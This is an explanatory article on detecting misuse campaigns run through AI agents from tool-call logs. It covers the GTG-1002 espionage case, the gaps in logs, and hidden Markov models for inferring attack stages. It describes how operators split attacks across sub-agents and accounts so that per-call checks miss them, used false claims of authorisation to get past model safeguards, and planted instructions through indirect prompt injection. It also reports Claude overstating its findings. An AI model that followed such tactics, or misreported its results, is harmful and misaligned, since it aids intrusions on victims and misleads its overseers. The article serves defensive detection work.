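# Detecting and attributing multistep misuse campaigns from logs of AI agent tool use

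## How a misuse campaign unfolds through an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, which other software carries out, and using the result to choose the next one. An agent can read files, run commands, query databases and send messages for hours with little human input. Most people use agents for everyday work such as writing software, but a few use them to break into networks or steal data. Such an operation may leave thousands of log entries, few of which look suspicious on their own. An investigator then has to work out from an incomplete record which entries belong together, what the actions were for and who was behind them.

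### Tool calls, sessions and traces

The smallest unit in the log is the tool call, one request by an agent to an external function, such as reading a file or sending a message. A call consists of the tool's name and its arguments (which file, which recipient), and the tool returns a result. A session is one bounded run of an agent, including its prompts, tool calls and results. A trace is the ordered record of the calls and results in a session. An agent that fixes a bug in a program might leave a trace of forty calls, most of them file reads.

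Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The MCP specification defines three roles. A host is the application that contains the language model and opens connections, a server offers tools or data, and a client is the connector inside the host that talks to a server. Their messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a text format for calling a named function in another program and returning the result. Anyone who writes a server can connect almost any tool to an agent, such as a calendar or a network scanner, and the calls will have the same format in the log. But the host and server may keep separate logs, and each log has gaps.

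A campaign is a set of actions that one actor takes toward a single harmful aim, often over many sessions or accounts. Security analysts describe a campaign's progress as a kill chain, a term borrowed from military targeting. It is an ordered series of stages, from choosing a victim to taking what the attacker came for. Analysts describe the individual steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. A tactic is an immediate goal, such as finding out what is on a network, and a technique is a way of reaching that goal. Each technique has a number.

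Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) illustrates how the catalogue applies to agent activity. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 recorded actions, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. In this sample, orchestration, the arrangement of many steps into one working whole, separated the high-risk actors from the rest, and technical skill no longer did. The sample includes only banned accounts on which Anthropic had enough detail, so it provides no evidence about actors whom Anthropic missed.

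### Directed agents and hijacked agents

The operator who writes an agent's prompts may be the attacker, with a harmful aim from the start, even if the prompts conceal it. In other cases the operator is innocent, and an outsider plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The agent treats the planted text as part of its task and acts on it with the operator's permissions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the printed record of a US hearing in December 2025, Royal Hansen of Google stated that protecting against it takes several layers: training the model to ignore such instructions, checks on inputs and outputs, and limits in the surrounding system.

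Misuse directed by the account holder and misuse through a hijacked agent can produce the same calls in the same order. In a hijacking, the account holder is a victim. A tool result redirects the agent, and its later actions no longer fit what its user asked for. A log that records the calls but not the results would omit the entry that distinguishes the two cases.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The fullest public account of a directed campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, disclosed it that November and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic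 confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The operators had built a software framework around Claude Code. After a human entered a target, the framework divided the attack into technical tasks, such as scanning a system or testing a credential, and assigned them to separate Claude sub-agents. It also collected the results and moved the attack from one stage to the next. The framework held the overall plan, and each sub-agent received its task without the wider purpose. The operators also told the model that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They relied overwhelmingly on open-source security programs, which they connected through MCP.

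Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. The last column below pairs each phase with a technique from MITRE ATT&CK's page on the campaign, although the two schemes do not match exactly.

| Phase | Work by the agent | Work by humans | A matching technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Target selection | Very little | Choose the target, start the framework | Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence |
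| 2. Reconnaissance | Catalogue services and systems, several targets at once | Almost none | Network Service Discovery |
| 3. Finding and testing weaknesses | Write and test code that exploits a weakness | Approve the move to active exploitation | Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| 4. Credentials and movement inside the network | Extract credentials, test where they work | Review credentials, authorise access to sensitive systems | Credentials In Files |
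| 5. Data collection | Query databases, sort findings by intelligence value | Approve what to take out | Exfiltration Over Web Service |
| 6. Documentation | Write up the whole operation in structured files | None | Generate Content |

By Anthropic's estimate the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A shorter web article of the same title by Anthropic puts human intervention at perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign, and the activity at its peak at thousands of requests, often several per second. (The article first had "thousands of requests per second", an error that Anthropic corrected the next day.)

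The percentage is an estimate that Anthropic inferred from the tempo and volume of requests and from patterns of activity, without defining a unit of tactical work. Measuring by clock time would give a different figure. In Anthropic's example of an exploitation sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes, and ten minutes is about 4 percent of four hours. Humans also did much work before the first request. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and that humans did it. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without the system.

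Anthropic could see only how Claude was used. The framework ran on the operators' side and the damage occurred on other organisations' networks, so Anthropic's logs captured them only to the extent that they appeared in prompts and tool results. Logan Graham, who heads a research team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, testified under oath to the House Committee on Homeland Security that the operators had spread the work over many accounts. Separate instances of Claude on these accounts performed parts of the attacks on different targets. He said the parts often seemed benign and formed a malicious pattern only when put together. One of Anthropic's automated systems flagged the activity within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive act. Human investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they identified them.

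The operators also had to check every result by hand, because Claude frequently overstated its findings. It listed credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. An investigator reading such a trace has much the same problem, since an agent's claim to have obtained a password is weak evidence that it did.

Outside specialists doubted parts of the account, especially how much of it others could verify. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the addresses and file traces that would let other defenders recognise the same attacker. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that detections for them already existed. Klein replied in the same CyberScoop article that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with partners. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and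 Infrastructure Security Agency, credited the company for the disclosure but noted that outsiders did not know which tasks the AI had really accelerated or how often humans had stepped in. Tiffany Saade of Cisco found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose provider was likely to notice, and suggested that the group wanted attention. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could.

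Saade's point is about motive and Easterly's is about the degree of automation, and the campaign could have had the structure Anthropic describes however those questions are answered. Beaumont's objection is more serious for anyone who wants to learn detection from this case, because the logs are not public and no outsider can run a detector over them and count what it catches. The MITRE page's entries follow Anthropic's account step by step, so they don't independently confirm it, though the page is somewhat more cautious about the culprit ("a likely China nexus espionage actor"). GTG-1002 is good evidence of how an operator can divide a campaign, as presumably are the later cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). But GTG-1002 is poor evidence of how often this happens or how well any method would detect it.

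### Why every step can pass a check

Splitting a campaign into separate tasks defeats a check that looks at one call at a time. For example, an agent with access to a company's files might make four calls to list the files in a folder, read a configuration file, run a summarising tool on the text and send the summary to an email address.

Suppose an agent lists a folder, opens a configuration file in it, summarizes the file, and sends the summary to an address. A new engineer who wants to know how a service is set up could produce the same four calls. But configuration files sometimes contain passwords, and if the summary includes one and the address belongs to an outsider, the calls are a theft. A filter that inspects each call separately sees only a folder name in the first, a file the agent has permission to read in the second, and text being shortened in the third. The fourth is a short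 message that may not reveal where its text came from. The harm comes from data moving from the second call to the fourth, which no single call shows.

Labels from the ATT&CK catalogue describe actions but not their purpose. Listing the files resembles File and Directory Discovery, and sending the summary resembles Exfiltration Over Web Service, but an automatic labeller could also attach both labels to the engineer's trace. An analyst has to infer the purpose from context, such as the original request, the content of the file and the identity of the recipient.

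Experiments with language-model agents show that tool calls that appear harmless individually can do harm in combination, and *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a defence therefore has to reason over whole sequences of actions. Even a whole session may not be enough to reveal misuse. If one account lists and reads the files while another sends the summary, each trace is shorter and looks more innocent than the original trace, and a reviewer who sees only one of them will not see a theft. GTG-1002 posed this problem across many accounts and roughly 30 targets.

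### Four judgements and three measures

An investigator of such a record has four judgements to make, and evidence that settles one of them may leave the others open.

Detection means judging that a session or group of sessions contains an attack. In the GTG-1002 case, an automated system flagged the activity and human reviewers confirmed the attack. Process attribution means assigning each recorded event to the activity that produced it. This is necessary when one log mixes several activities, such as an employee's normal work and an intruder's use of the same account, or intrusions against several targets at once.

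Campaign linking means judging whether separate sessions belong to the same campaign, without naming the actor. Anthropic's investigators did this as they traced one account after another over ten days. Actor attribution names the account holder, person, group or state responsible. For this, Anthropic relied on other evidence: the infrastructure through which the operators reached Claude, their choice of targets, and usage logs that showed a nine-to-six working day, lunch breaks, free weekends and a pause on a Chinese holiday. Anthropic could be wrong about the state behind GTG-1002 and still be right to group the accounts into one campaign. If an outsider has hijacked an agent, an investigator may link every session correctly but accuse the wrong person by naming the account holder.

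Three measures describe how well a detector performs. Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks. For example, if 100 of 10,000 sessions are attacks, a detector might flag 90 of them along with 99 of the 9,900 harmless sessions. Its recall is then 90 percent and its false-positive rate is 1 percent, but its precision is 90 out of 189, or about 48 percent, so more than half of the flagged sessions are harmless.

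## What tool-use logs record and what they miss

When an agent reads a file and emails a summary of it, several parties may record part of what happened: the company that runs the model, the organisation that runs the agent, the mail service, and the file's owner. None of them has the whole record, and their logs often lack a common reference that would let an investigator match entries across them.

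### Four observers

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the path of a tool call. The model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the tool server, the server returns a result, and the client passes the result to the model. The table shows what each party can see if it keeps the data it handles, though many do not.

| Observer | Prompts | Arguments and results | Times | Identities |
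|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Everything sent to its own models | Calls the model requests, and whatever results the host sends back | Arrival of each request | Account, payment details, network address |
| Organisation running the agent | All | All, for the tools it monitors | Departure and return of each call | Employee, machine, agent |
| Tool server | None | Those of its own calls | Arrival of each call | The credential sent with the call, sometimes the name of the client program |
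| Victim | None | Only effects, such as a login or a database query | Time of each effect | Source address, account used |

After the model requests a tool call, the provider relies on the host to report what happened. If the host runs a script and returns only "done", the provider learns nothing about what the script did. The provider also doesn't see work that people do by hand or that the operator gives to another company's model.

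The organisation running the agent is in the best position to record its tool use, and often does so through a proxy, a program that relays traffic and can copy it. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes, but does not implement, a proxy between the MCP client and its servers that would observe every call and response. Such a proxy would miss the user's original prompt and the use of any built-in tool that doesn't go through MCP. If the organisation is itself the attacker, then the attacker holds the fullest record.

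A tool server's logs cover only part of an agent's activity. They might record a request to run a database query but not what the user asked for or which other servers the agent called. Tyk's *How to audit Model Context Protocol (MCP) server access and activity logs* describes this separation of client and server logs as a blind spot, though Tyk sells software for managing such traffic and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

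The victim has the best evidence of what happened, including whether a stolen password worked. But its logs may not show that an AI agent was involved. Even on a company's own laptops, security software attributes an agent's commands to the developer, because they run under the developer's account.

### The fields of a useful record

A record of a tool call should let an investigator put calls in order, match them across logs and follow data from one call to another. In the invented example below, a reporting agent has read a configuration file and is sending a summary to an outside address. Several values are hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from content. Identical content always gives the same hash.

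| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time, duration, clock | 14 September 2026, 10:32:07.120 UTC; 340 ms; host's clock | Ordering calls |
| Session and sequence number | s-118, call 42 | Grouping calls and noticing missing numbers |
| Trace ID | 9f3a | Finding the same task in other logs |
| Call ID and parent ID | c-42, parent c-40 | Showing which step launched this one |
| Person and authority | u-27, weekly report job | Showing on whose behalf the agent acted |
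| Agent and model | report-agent 2.3, with the model's name and version | Identifying the software |
| Tool and hash of its description | send_message, b71e | Noticing a tool that has changed |
| Arguments | Outside address; body of 612 characters, hash 44d0 | Showing where data went |
| Source of the data | c-41, a read of deploy.yaml | Connecting the read to the send |
| Result | Accepted, no error | Separating attempts from completed actions |

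The log includes a hash of the tool's description because, as Narayan and colleagues point out, a server can change a tool's definition after the user has approved it.

Trace and parent identifiers come from the monitoring of ordinary software, where one request may pass through dozens of programs. The program that starts a task creates a trace ID, and every later program copies it into its own log. Each operation also has its own ID and records the ID of the operation that launched it, its parent. An investigator can then rebuild the task as a tree. (Engineers call the whole tree a trace, which may be wider than the record of one agent session.)

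A parent ID shows which step launched a call but not where the call's data came from. In the example, the agent's planning step c-40 launched both the read and the send, so the tree places them side by side without linking them. The link is in a separate field for the data's source, which the host can fill in reliably only if it tracks content as it moves. A hash helps only when the agent sends an exact copy, because paraphrased text has a different hash.

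### Logging standards and the MCP specification

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring data, has made the main attempt at a common format for such records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines field names for the agent, its version, the model and the conversation, and makes the chat history opt-in. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added details of tool calls, version 1.39 added MCP conventions, and the conventions were still in development that May. OpenTelemetry has since moved them to a separate repository, which TrueFoundry also describes as in development. Honeycomb notes that Claude Code can already emit the conversation, model and tool names in this format.

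TinyFish observes that these fields identify which software ran but not who authorised the agent to act or within what limits, so they meet a developer's needs but not an auditor's.

Narayan and colleagues write that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification does not require audit logging of tool calls, and this remains true of the 28 July 2026 revision. The specification says that clients SHOULD "Log tool usage for audit purposes", but in technical standards SHOULD marks a recommendation and MUST a requirement, so a client that keeps no log still complies. Narayan and colleagues also conclude that multistep attacks leave no trace at the protocol level. That is too strong, because the messages do cross the connection and their own proxy would record them, although the specification does not ensure that anyone keeps a copy.

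The July revision also made it harder for a tool server to group calls, because it removed protocol-level sessions and the session identifier that clients and servers used to exchange, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Such a session was a connection between two programs, not an agent's run. Each request now stands alone. A server can still group requests by credential, by a trace ID if the client supplies one, or by a handle. A handle is an identifier, like a shopping basket number, that the server issues in one result and the model repeats in later calls. Clients should also name themselves in each request, but they don't have to, and the name is self-reported.

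The revision did, however, standardize the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers so that traces can be correlated across different development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol's Python kit now traces every message by default. The revision also deprecated the Logging feature, which an investigator could easily mistake for an audit log. Servers used it to send diagnostic messages to clients that asked for them, and Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) forbids including credentials or personal information in those messages.

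Vendors differ in what they log and whether they log by default. commercetools (2026), which runs software for online shops, announced logs of tool calls with five fields: the event, its outcome, a session ID, the tool's name and the duration. An investigator could see from these that a tool ran, but not what it acted on. Zscaler, a security company, offers a tool server that records calls only if the administrator turns logging on, according to the company's *Tool-Call Audit Logging*.

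### Elastic's record of its own developers

The largest collection described here comes from Elastic, which makes search and security software. The company gave hundreds of its developers Cursor, an AI programming agent, and then realised that it had no record of what the agent did. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* explains how the company built one. Cursor can run an outside program at fixed points in its work, such as before a shell command or after a file edit. Elastic attached a script of about 280 lines to these points. The script approves every action and writes a line to a file, which software already on the machine sends to a central database.

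In two months the script produced over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. That is about 11,800 events per machine, or roughly 200 a day. There were presumably fewer tool calls than events, because a single shell command can trigger one event before it runs, another after it, and a third if it succeeds.

File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. Agents constantly read files that hold connection settings, and sometimes passwords, so a single such read is weak evidence of theft. Elastic suggests comparing a machine's activity with its own past. If a machine normally has about four such reads a day, twenty in an hour outside the project's folder are worth investigating. The company also found more than 300 MCP servers in use, 86 percent of them used by only one or two people, so a rule that flagged every rarely used server would flag most of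 them.

In each record, Elastic's script logs the user, machine, agent, model, session, tool, command and file path. The fields named in Elastic's sample include no trace or parent identifier, and the script deliberately omits prompts, model responses and file contents. The logs can therefore show that an agent ran a command, but not whether the user asked for it or a planted instruction caused it. Elastic acknowledges that the logs do not show intent.

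Collection also failed without anyone noticing at first, because Cursor loads the script's settings only when it starts. The deployment looked successful on every machine, but no data arrived until people restarted Cursor. If the script crashes, Cursor keeps running and the log is missing an entry. A developer with administrator rights can also remove the script. In response, Elastic looks for machines that are active but have stopped sending events.

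### Prompt logs on attackers' machines

Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, studied prompt logs, which Elastic chose not to keep. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave these logs on the machines where they run, and Talos collected logs and related files that malicious users had left behind. In most cases, the users had got past a model's safeguards with little more than a claim of permission or ownership.

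The logs can be very detailed. Those from two long sessions recorded more than 4,200 tool actions by a Chinese-speaking operator's agent, mostly shell commands. The operator described the work as a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking exercise on practice targets, but the targets appeared to be live services, including surveillance-camera platforms. Another operator left 64 sessions in Brazilian Portuguese. Some evidence in those sessions, including a security company's report, suggested legitimate consultancy. Other evidence suggested misuse, such as password attacks on a shared server that the operator had acknowledged did not belong to the target.

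Even these records were incomplete. For one operator who stole credentials through a known software flaw, Talos recovered instruction files, tools and output but no conversation. The logs of a bulk-mail operation confirmed that the model had drafted campaign messages but not that anyone had sent them. In a case of cryptocurrency mining on other people's machines, payment records proved that the mining took place, but the recovered conversations did not connect the AI to the mining tools.

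Talos could study only people who carelessly left their files where researchers could find them, and it gives no figure for how many others did not. Its cases show what a prompt log can contain, but they can't be used to estimate how often an investigator will have one.

### Kinds of gap

The simplest gap is a missing step, as when Elastic's script was not yet running. A log can also contain extra steps. Under the new MCP revision, a client that loses its connection while waiting for a result must resend the request under a new ID, so an action the agent intended once may appear twice.

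Logs can also record a step but hide its arguments. An example in Archestra's *What a real MCP audit trail for tool calls looks like* replaces a secret key with a note of its length. This protects the key, but it prevents an investigator from checking whether the call used a particular stolen key. Content is also missing when a command runs a script and the log includes the script's name but not its text.

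Clock errors can make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose a host's clock is three seconds fast. The agent reads a file at 10:00:02, but the host records the read at 10:00:05. The agent sends the contents at 10:00:03, and the mail server, whose clock is right, records that time. The combined log then shows the send before the read, so the theft seems impossible. Coarse timestamps can also obscure the order of events. Elastic's sample record gives the time to the second, while the GTG-1002 operation often made several requests per second. Sequence numbers from the host solve the problem within one log but not between logs.

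Short log retention removes the records of a long campaign's early stages. One attack toolkit that Talos examined was used to run campaigns over several months. Elastic's script deletes local files after 30 days and relies on the central copy, so a machine that never sent its events would lose them permanently.

Finally, some activity happens outside the observer's logs. Talos watched one user give up on a model that refused and switch to an uncensored one, which did the task. The first model's provider would see only the refusal. If the second model runs on the user's own computer, no provider logs the rest, although the victim may still record the effects.

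A small calculation shows how quickly gaps add up. Suppose an attack has seven steps and a log captures each one independently with probability 0.6. The chance that it holds the full chain is

0.6⁷ ≈ 0.028, or about 3 percent.

The chance that it holds at least four steps is the sum of the chances of exactly four, five, six and seven:

0.290 + 0.261 + 0.131 + 0.028 = 0.710, or about 71 percent.

So a detector that needs the complete sequence will almost always fail, while one that can work from a majority of the steps has a fair chance. But the harm may come from two particular steps, such as reading a secret and sending it out. Both appear in the log with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so at least one is missing in 64 percent of cases, however many other steps were logged.

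Assuming that steps are recorded independently is generous, or at least convenient. If a machine instead records everything with the same probability of 0.6, and otherwise records nothing, the full chain and the pair each appear 60 percent of the time, and the other 40 percent of cases leave no record. Two logs with the same average coverage can therefore require quite different detectors. An attacker who chooses which steps to hide will impair detection more than either calculation suggests.

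### The privacy cost of fuller logs

Recording more could narrow most of these gaps, but most of the people recorded would be innocent. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions with 100 attacks, keeping every prompt and result would mean storing the content of 9,900 harmless sessions. Programmers' sessions contain unreleased code, and other people's may contain medical or legal questions. A complete log is also worth stealing because it collects the passwords that agents encountered.

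For these reasons, an earlier version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required software that captured prompts to let users turn the capture off. Elastic collected only metadata, hid the fields from its general security staff, and told employees before the rollout what it would collect and who could read it. It reports no objection in principle. Collecting only metadata left Elastic without evidence of intent, and even metadata can reveal a secret when someone types one into a command.

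Hashes are a partial compromise, since they let an investigator test whether two calls carried the same text without storing the text. Anyone who obtains the log can still guess a short password by hashing likely candidates until one matches. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this, but then two organisations can compare hashes only if they share the key. Another option is to keep full content for a few weeks and metadata for much longer, though this loses the most evidence when a campaign is slow.

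### Whether prompts are the best evidence

If an organisation can keep only one kind of record, there is an argument for keeping the prompts. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) contrasts agents with older computer systems, where defenders learned of an attack from events that had already happened. The instructions in an agent's prompt may contain the plan in ordinary language before the agent acts, for example to summarise a configuration file and post the summary to an address.

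His formal argument uses a chain of four variables: the attacker's aim G, the prompt P, the execution E and the log L.

G → P → E → L

The arrows mean that each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero if Y is no help, and one bit if Y settles a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, then gives

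I(G;P) ≥ I(G;E) ≥ I(G;L).

Each step between the prompt and the log can lose or blur information about the user's aim but cannot add any. A tool may fail, the model may refuse, or the log may omit the tool call's arguments. Azarafrooz concludes that a detector should read prompts as they arrive, because no analysis of the log can recover information lost in earlier steps.

The theorem is sound, and the point about timing is good, since a provider that recognises a plan in the prompt can stop it, but the chain is the weak part of the argument. If half of the people who ask an agent to test a company's network are hired testers, half are intruders, and all of them write the same claim of authorisation, the prompt carries zero bits about their aim. The company knows whether it hired a tester, so its answer supplies the full bit. The inequality doesn't limit this information because it never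 passed through the prompt.

The same point holds for logs. The information in prompts and logs together is

I(G;P,L) = I(G;P) + I(G;L|P),

where the last term is what the log adds for someone who has already read the prompt. In a strict chain this term is zero. It is positive whenever the aim can affect the log by another route, as when an operator uses a stolen password by hand or gives part of the work to a second model. Hijacked agents break the chain in their own way, because the user's prompt is innocent and the attacker's instructions arrive in a tool result. And the inequality compares a complete set of prompts with a complete log, whereas a real observer usually has part of each.

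In Talos's cases, the prompts revealed one user's aim but not another's. One user began by asking for help to test the defences of a home network, but later prompts revealed an interest in attacking with what were apparently nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The bulk mailer told the model that the recipients were his own former users, and the model accepted this. Someone reading only the prompts would have had little more evidence than the model had. Talos found that the dataset names pointed to other companies' customers, and that people had complained publicly about the same domain harvesting contacts between 2009 and 2011.

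Prompts are a good place to look first, particularly for a provider that can act on them, but a claim made in a prompt needs checking against evidence its writer did not control. A second source also helps fill ordinary gaps. If two observers each capture every step independently with probability 0.6, the probability that at least one captures a given step is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The chance of recovering the full seven-step chain rises from 3 percent to about 30, and that of recovering the read-then-send pair from 36 percent to about 71. To combine the logs, the investigator has to recognise which entries describe the same call. Without a shared trace ID, the investigator has to match entries by time and content, the details most likely to be wrong or hidden.

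## Inferring attack stages with hidden Markov models

An attack moves through stages, such as exploring a system or sending data out of it. Logs don't record these stages, so an investigator has to infer them from the order of the tool calls. A hidden Markov model (HMM) does this by calculating the probability of each stage from the sequence of calls. Security researchers have applied HMMs to computer intrusions for more than twenty years, and in 2026 the ChainWatch design applied them to the tool calls of AI agents.

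### The parts of the model

An HMM describes a sequence of hidden states, here the stages of an attack, and a sequence of observations, here the recorded tool calls. Each state in the sequence produces one observation. To specify a model, an analyst lists the possible states and supplies three sets of probabilities. The initial probabilities π give the chance of starting in each state. Each entry aᵢⱼ of the transition matrix A is the chance that state j follows state i. Each entry bⱼ(k) of the emission matrix B is the chance that state j produces an observation of type k.

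The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one and that each observation depends only on the state that produced it. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents, but they keep the calculation short.

A small example model has three states (ordinary work, reconnaissance and exfiltration) and three types of call (list, read and send). Its numbers are invented for illustration.

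| State | Initial | To ordinary | To reconnaissance | To exfiltration | List | Read | Send |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Reconnaissance | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Exfiltration | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The three "To" columns form A and the last three columns form B. In this model, someone doing ordinary work has a 2 percent chance of turning to reconnaissance before the next call and cannot go straight to exfiltration. Ordinary work consists mostly of reads, reconnaissance mostly of listings, and exfiltration mostly of sends. But every state can produce every type of call, so a single call is not enough to identify the stage.

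### The forward recursion

The forward recursion answers the question an analyst has while a session is running: given the calls so far, which stage is the session probably in now? It keeps one number for each state, αₜ(i), the joint probability of the first t calls and of being in state i at call t. The rules are

α₁(i) = πᵢ bᵢ(o₁)

αₜ₊₁(j) = [Σᵢ αₜ(i) aᵢⱼ] bⱼ(oₜ₊₁),

where oₜ is the call recorded at step t. The sum in brackets predicts the next state from the current ones. The factor after it updates the prediction with the new call. Dividing each α by their total gives the probability of each state.

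Suppose the session contains the calls list, list, read, send, send. After the first listing, the values are 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.196 for ordinary work, 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 for reconnaissance, and 0 for exfiltration. The probability that the session is not in the ordinary state is 0.012 / 0.208, or 5.8 percent.

For the second call, the prediction is

- ordinary work: 0.196 × 0.98 + 0.012 × 0.05 = 0.19268
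- reconnaissance: 0.196 × 0.02 + 0.012 × 0.75 = 0.01292
- exfiltration: 0.012 × 0.20 = 0.00240.

The call is another listing, so the update multiplies these by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The results are 0.038536, 0.007752 and 0.000240, which total 0.046528. The last two make up 17.2 percent of that total. Repeating the two steps for the other calls gives the following percentages.

| Call | Ordinary | Reconnaissance | Exfiltration | Not ordinary |
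|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List | 94.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| 2. List | 82.8 | 16.7 | 0.5 | 17.2 |
| 3. Read | 91.4 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 4. Send | 79.0 | 6.3 | 14.7 | 21.0 |
| 5. Send | 47.5 | 5.2 | 47.3 | 52.5 |

The read halves the suspicion because reads are more than twice as common in ordinary work as in the other two states. The first send raises it to 21 percent, and the second, an identical call, raises it to more than 50 percent. A check that scored each call separately would give both sends the same score.

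The recursion also takes little computation. A trace of forty calls has 3⁴⁰ possible state sequences, about 12 billion billion, but the recursion needs only about a dozen multiplications per call.

The final probability depends heavily on how common attacks are. With a 2 percent chance of an attack starting at every call, 64 percent of fifty-call sessions would contain one, which is far too high for most organisations. If both values of 0.02 become 0.0002 and both values of 0.98 become 0.9998, about 1 percent of fifty-call sessions contain an attack, the same share as in the earlier example of 10,000 sessions. The same five calls then give a final probability of 1.0 percent instead of 52.5 percent. The order of the calls is still evidence, since it raises the probability to about fifty times the initial 0.02 percent, but it is far from enough to accuse anyone.

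### An unrecorded call

Now suppose the host's sequence numbers show a gap where the fourth call should be. The session may still have changed stage during that call, so the analyst applies the prediction step but skips the update because there is no observation.

After the read, the probability of a non-ordinary state is 8.6 percent. Prediction alone raises it to 10.0 percent, because more probability moves from the ordinary state into reconnaissance than returns to it from attacks ending. The final send then raises it to 25.0 percent, less than half of the 52.5 percent that the complete log gives. An analyst who didn't notice the gap would treat the log as a four-call session and calculate 21.0 percent.

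Skipping one update is equivalent to using the transition matrix twice:

P(sₜ₊₂ = j | sₜ = i) = Σᵣ aᵢᵣ aᵣⱼ = (A²)ᵢⱼ,

where sₜ is the state at step t. For g missing calls in a row, the matrix is Aᵍ⁺¹. In the example, a session can't go from ordinary work to exfiltration between two consecutive calls, but across one missing call it can, with probability 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004. Tijjani, Ghita and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Recurrent Hidden Markov Learning Framework for Multi-Stage Advanced Persistent Threat Prediction*, use powers of the transition matrix in this way for attack steps that sensors missed.

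This treatment is right only if calls go missing regardless of their type. If a log loses sends more often than reads, a gap is evidence about the attack stage, and the model should include "missing" as a fourth type of observation with its own column in B. The analyst also has to know how many calls are missing, which is why sequence numbers matter.

### Reconstructing the whole sequence

After a session has ended, an investigator usually wants the full history of stages. The Viterbi algorithm finds the single most probable sequence of states for the recorded calls. It works like the forward recursion but replaces the sum with a maximum:

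δₜ₊₁(j) = maxᵢ [δₜ(i) aᵢⱼ] bⱼ(oₜ₊₁),

starting from δ₁(i) = πᵢ bᵢ(o₁). At each step it also stores which earlier state gave the maximum. Once it reaches the last call, it follows these stored links backwards to recover the path.

For the five calls, the most probable path is ordinary work throughout, with a probability of 0.000253. The most probable path that contains an attack is two calls of reconnaissance followed by three of exfiltration, with a probability of 0.000075. Viterbi therefore labels every call as ordinary, although the forward recursion gives a probability above one half that the last call is in an attack state.

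Both results are correct. The all-ordinary path holds 46 percent of the total probability and the best attack path only 14 percent, but the paths that end in an attack state together hold more than the all-ordinary path. A tool that displayed only the Viterbi path would show the investigator a clean session, so tools should also show the probability of each state.

The forward-backward algorithm supplies these probabilities for the whole session. It adds a backward pass, which computes βₜ(i), the probability of all the later calls given state i at step t:

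βₜ(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ bⱼ(oₜ₊₁) βₜ₊₁(j),

with β equal to 1 at the last call. The probability of state i at step t, given the whole record, is then αₜ(i) βₜ(i) divided by the total probability of the record. For the read at call 3, the chance of a non-ordinary state was 8.6 percent when the call happened. With both sends known, it is 50.4 percent. An unremarkable read has become a possible theft because of what came after it, which is how a human investigator would reason too.

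### Estimating the probabilities

So far the example has taken the probabilities as given. If experts have labelled every call in a large set of traces with its stage, the probabilities can be estimated by counting. The estimate of aᵢⱼ is the number of moves from i to j divided by the number of moves out of i. Small samples need a correction, since a move that never occurred in the data would otherwise get a probability of zero. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits ordinary Markov chains to agent traces to study their reliability, adds one to every count to avoid this.

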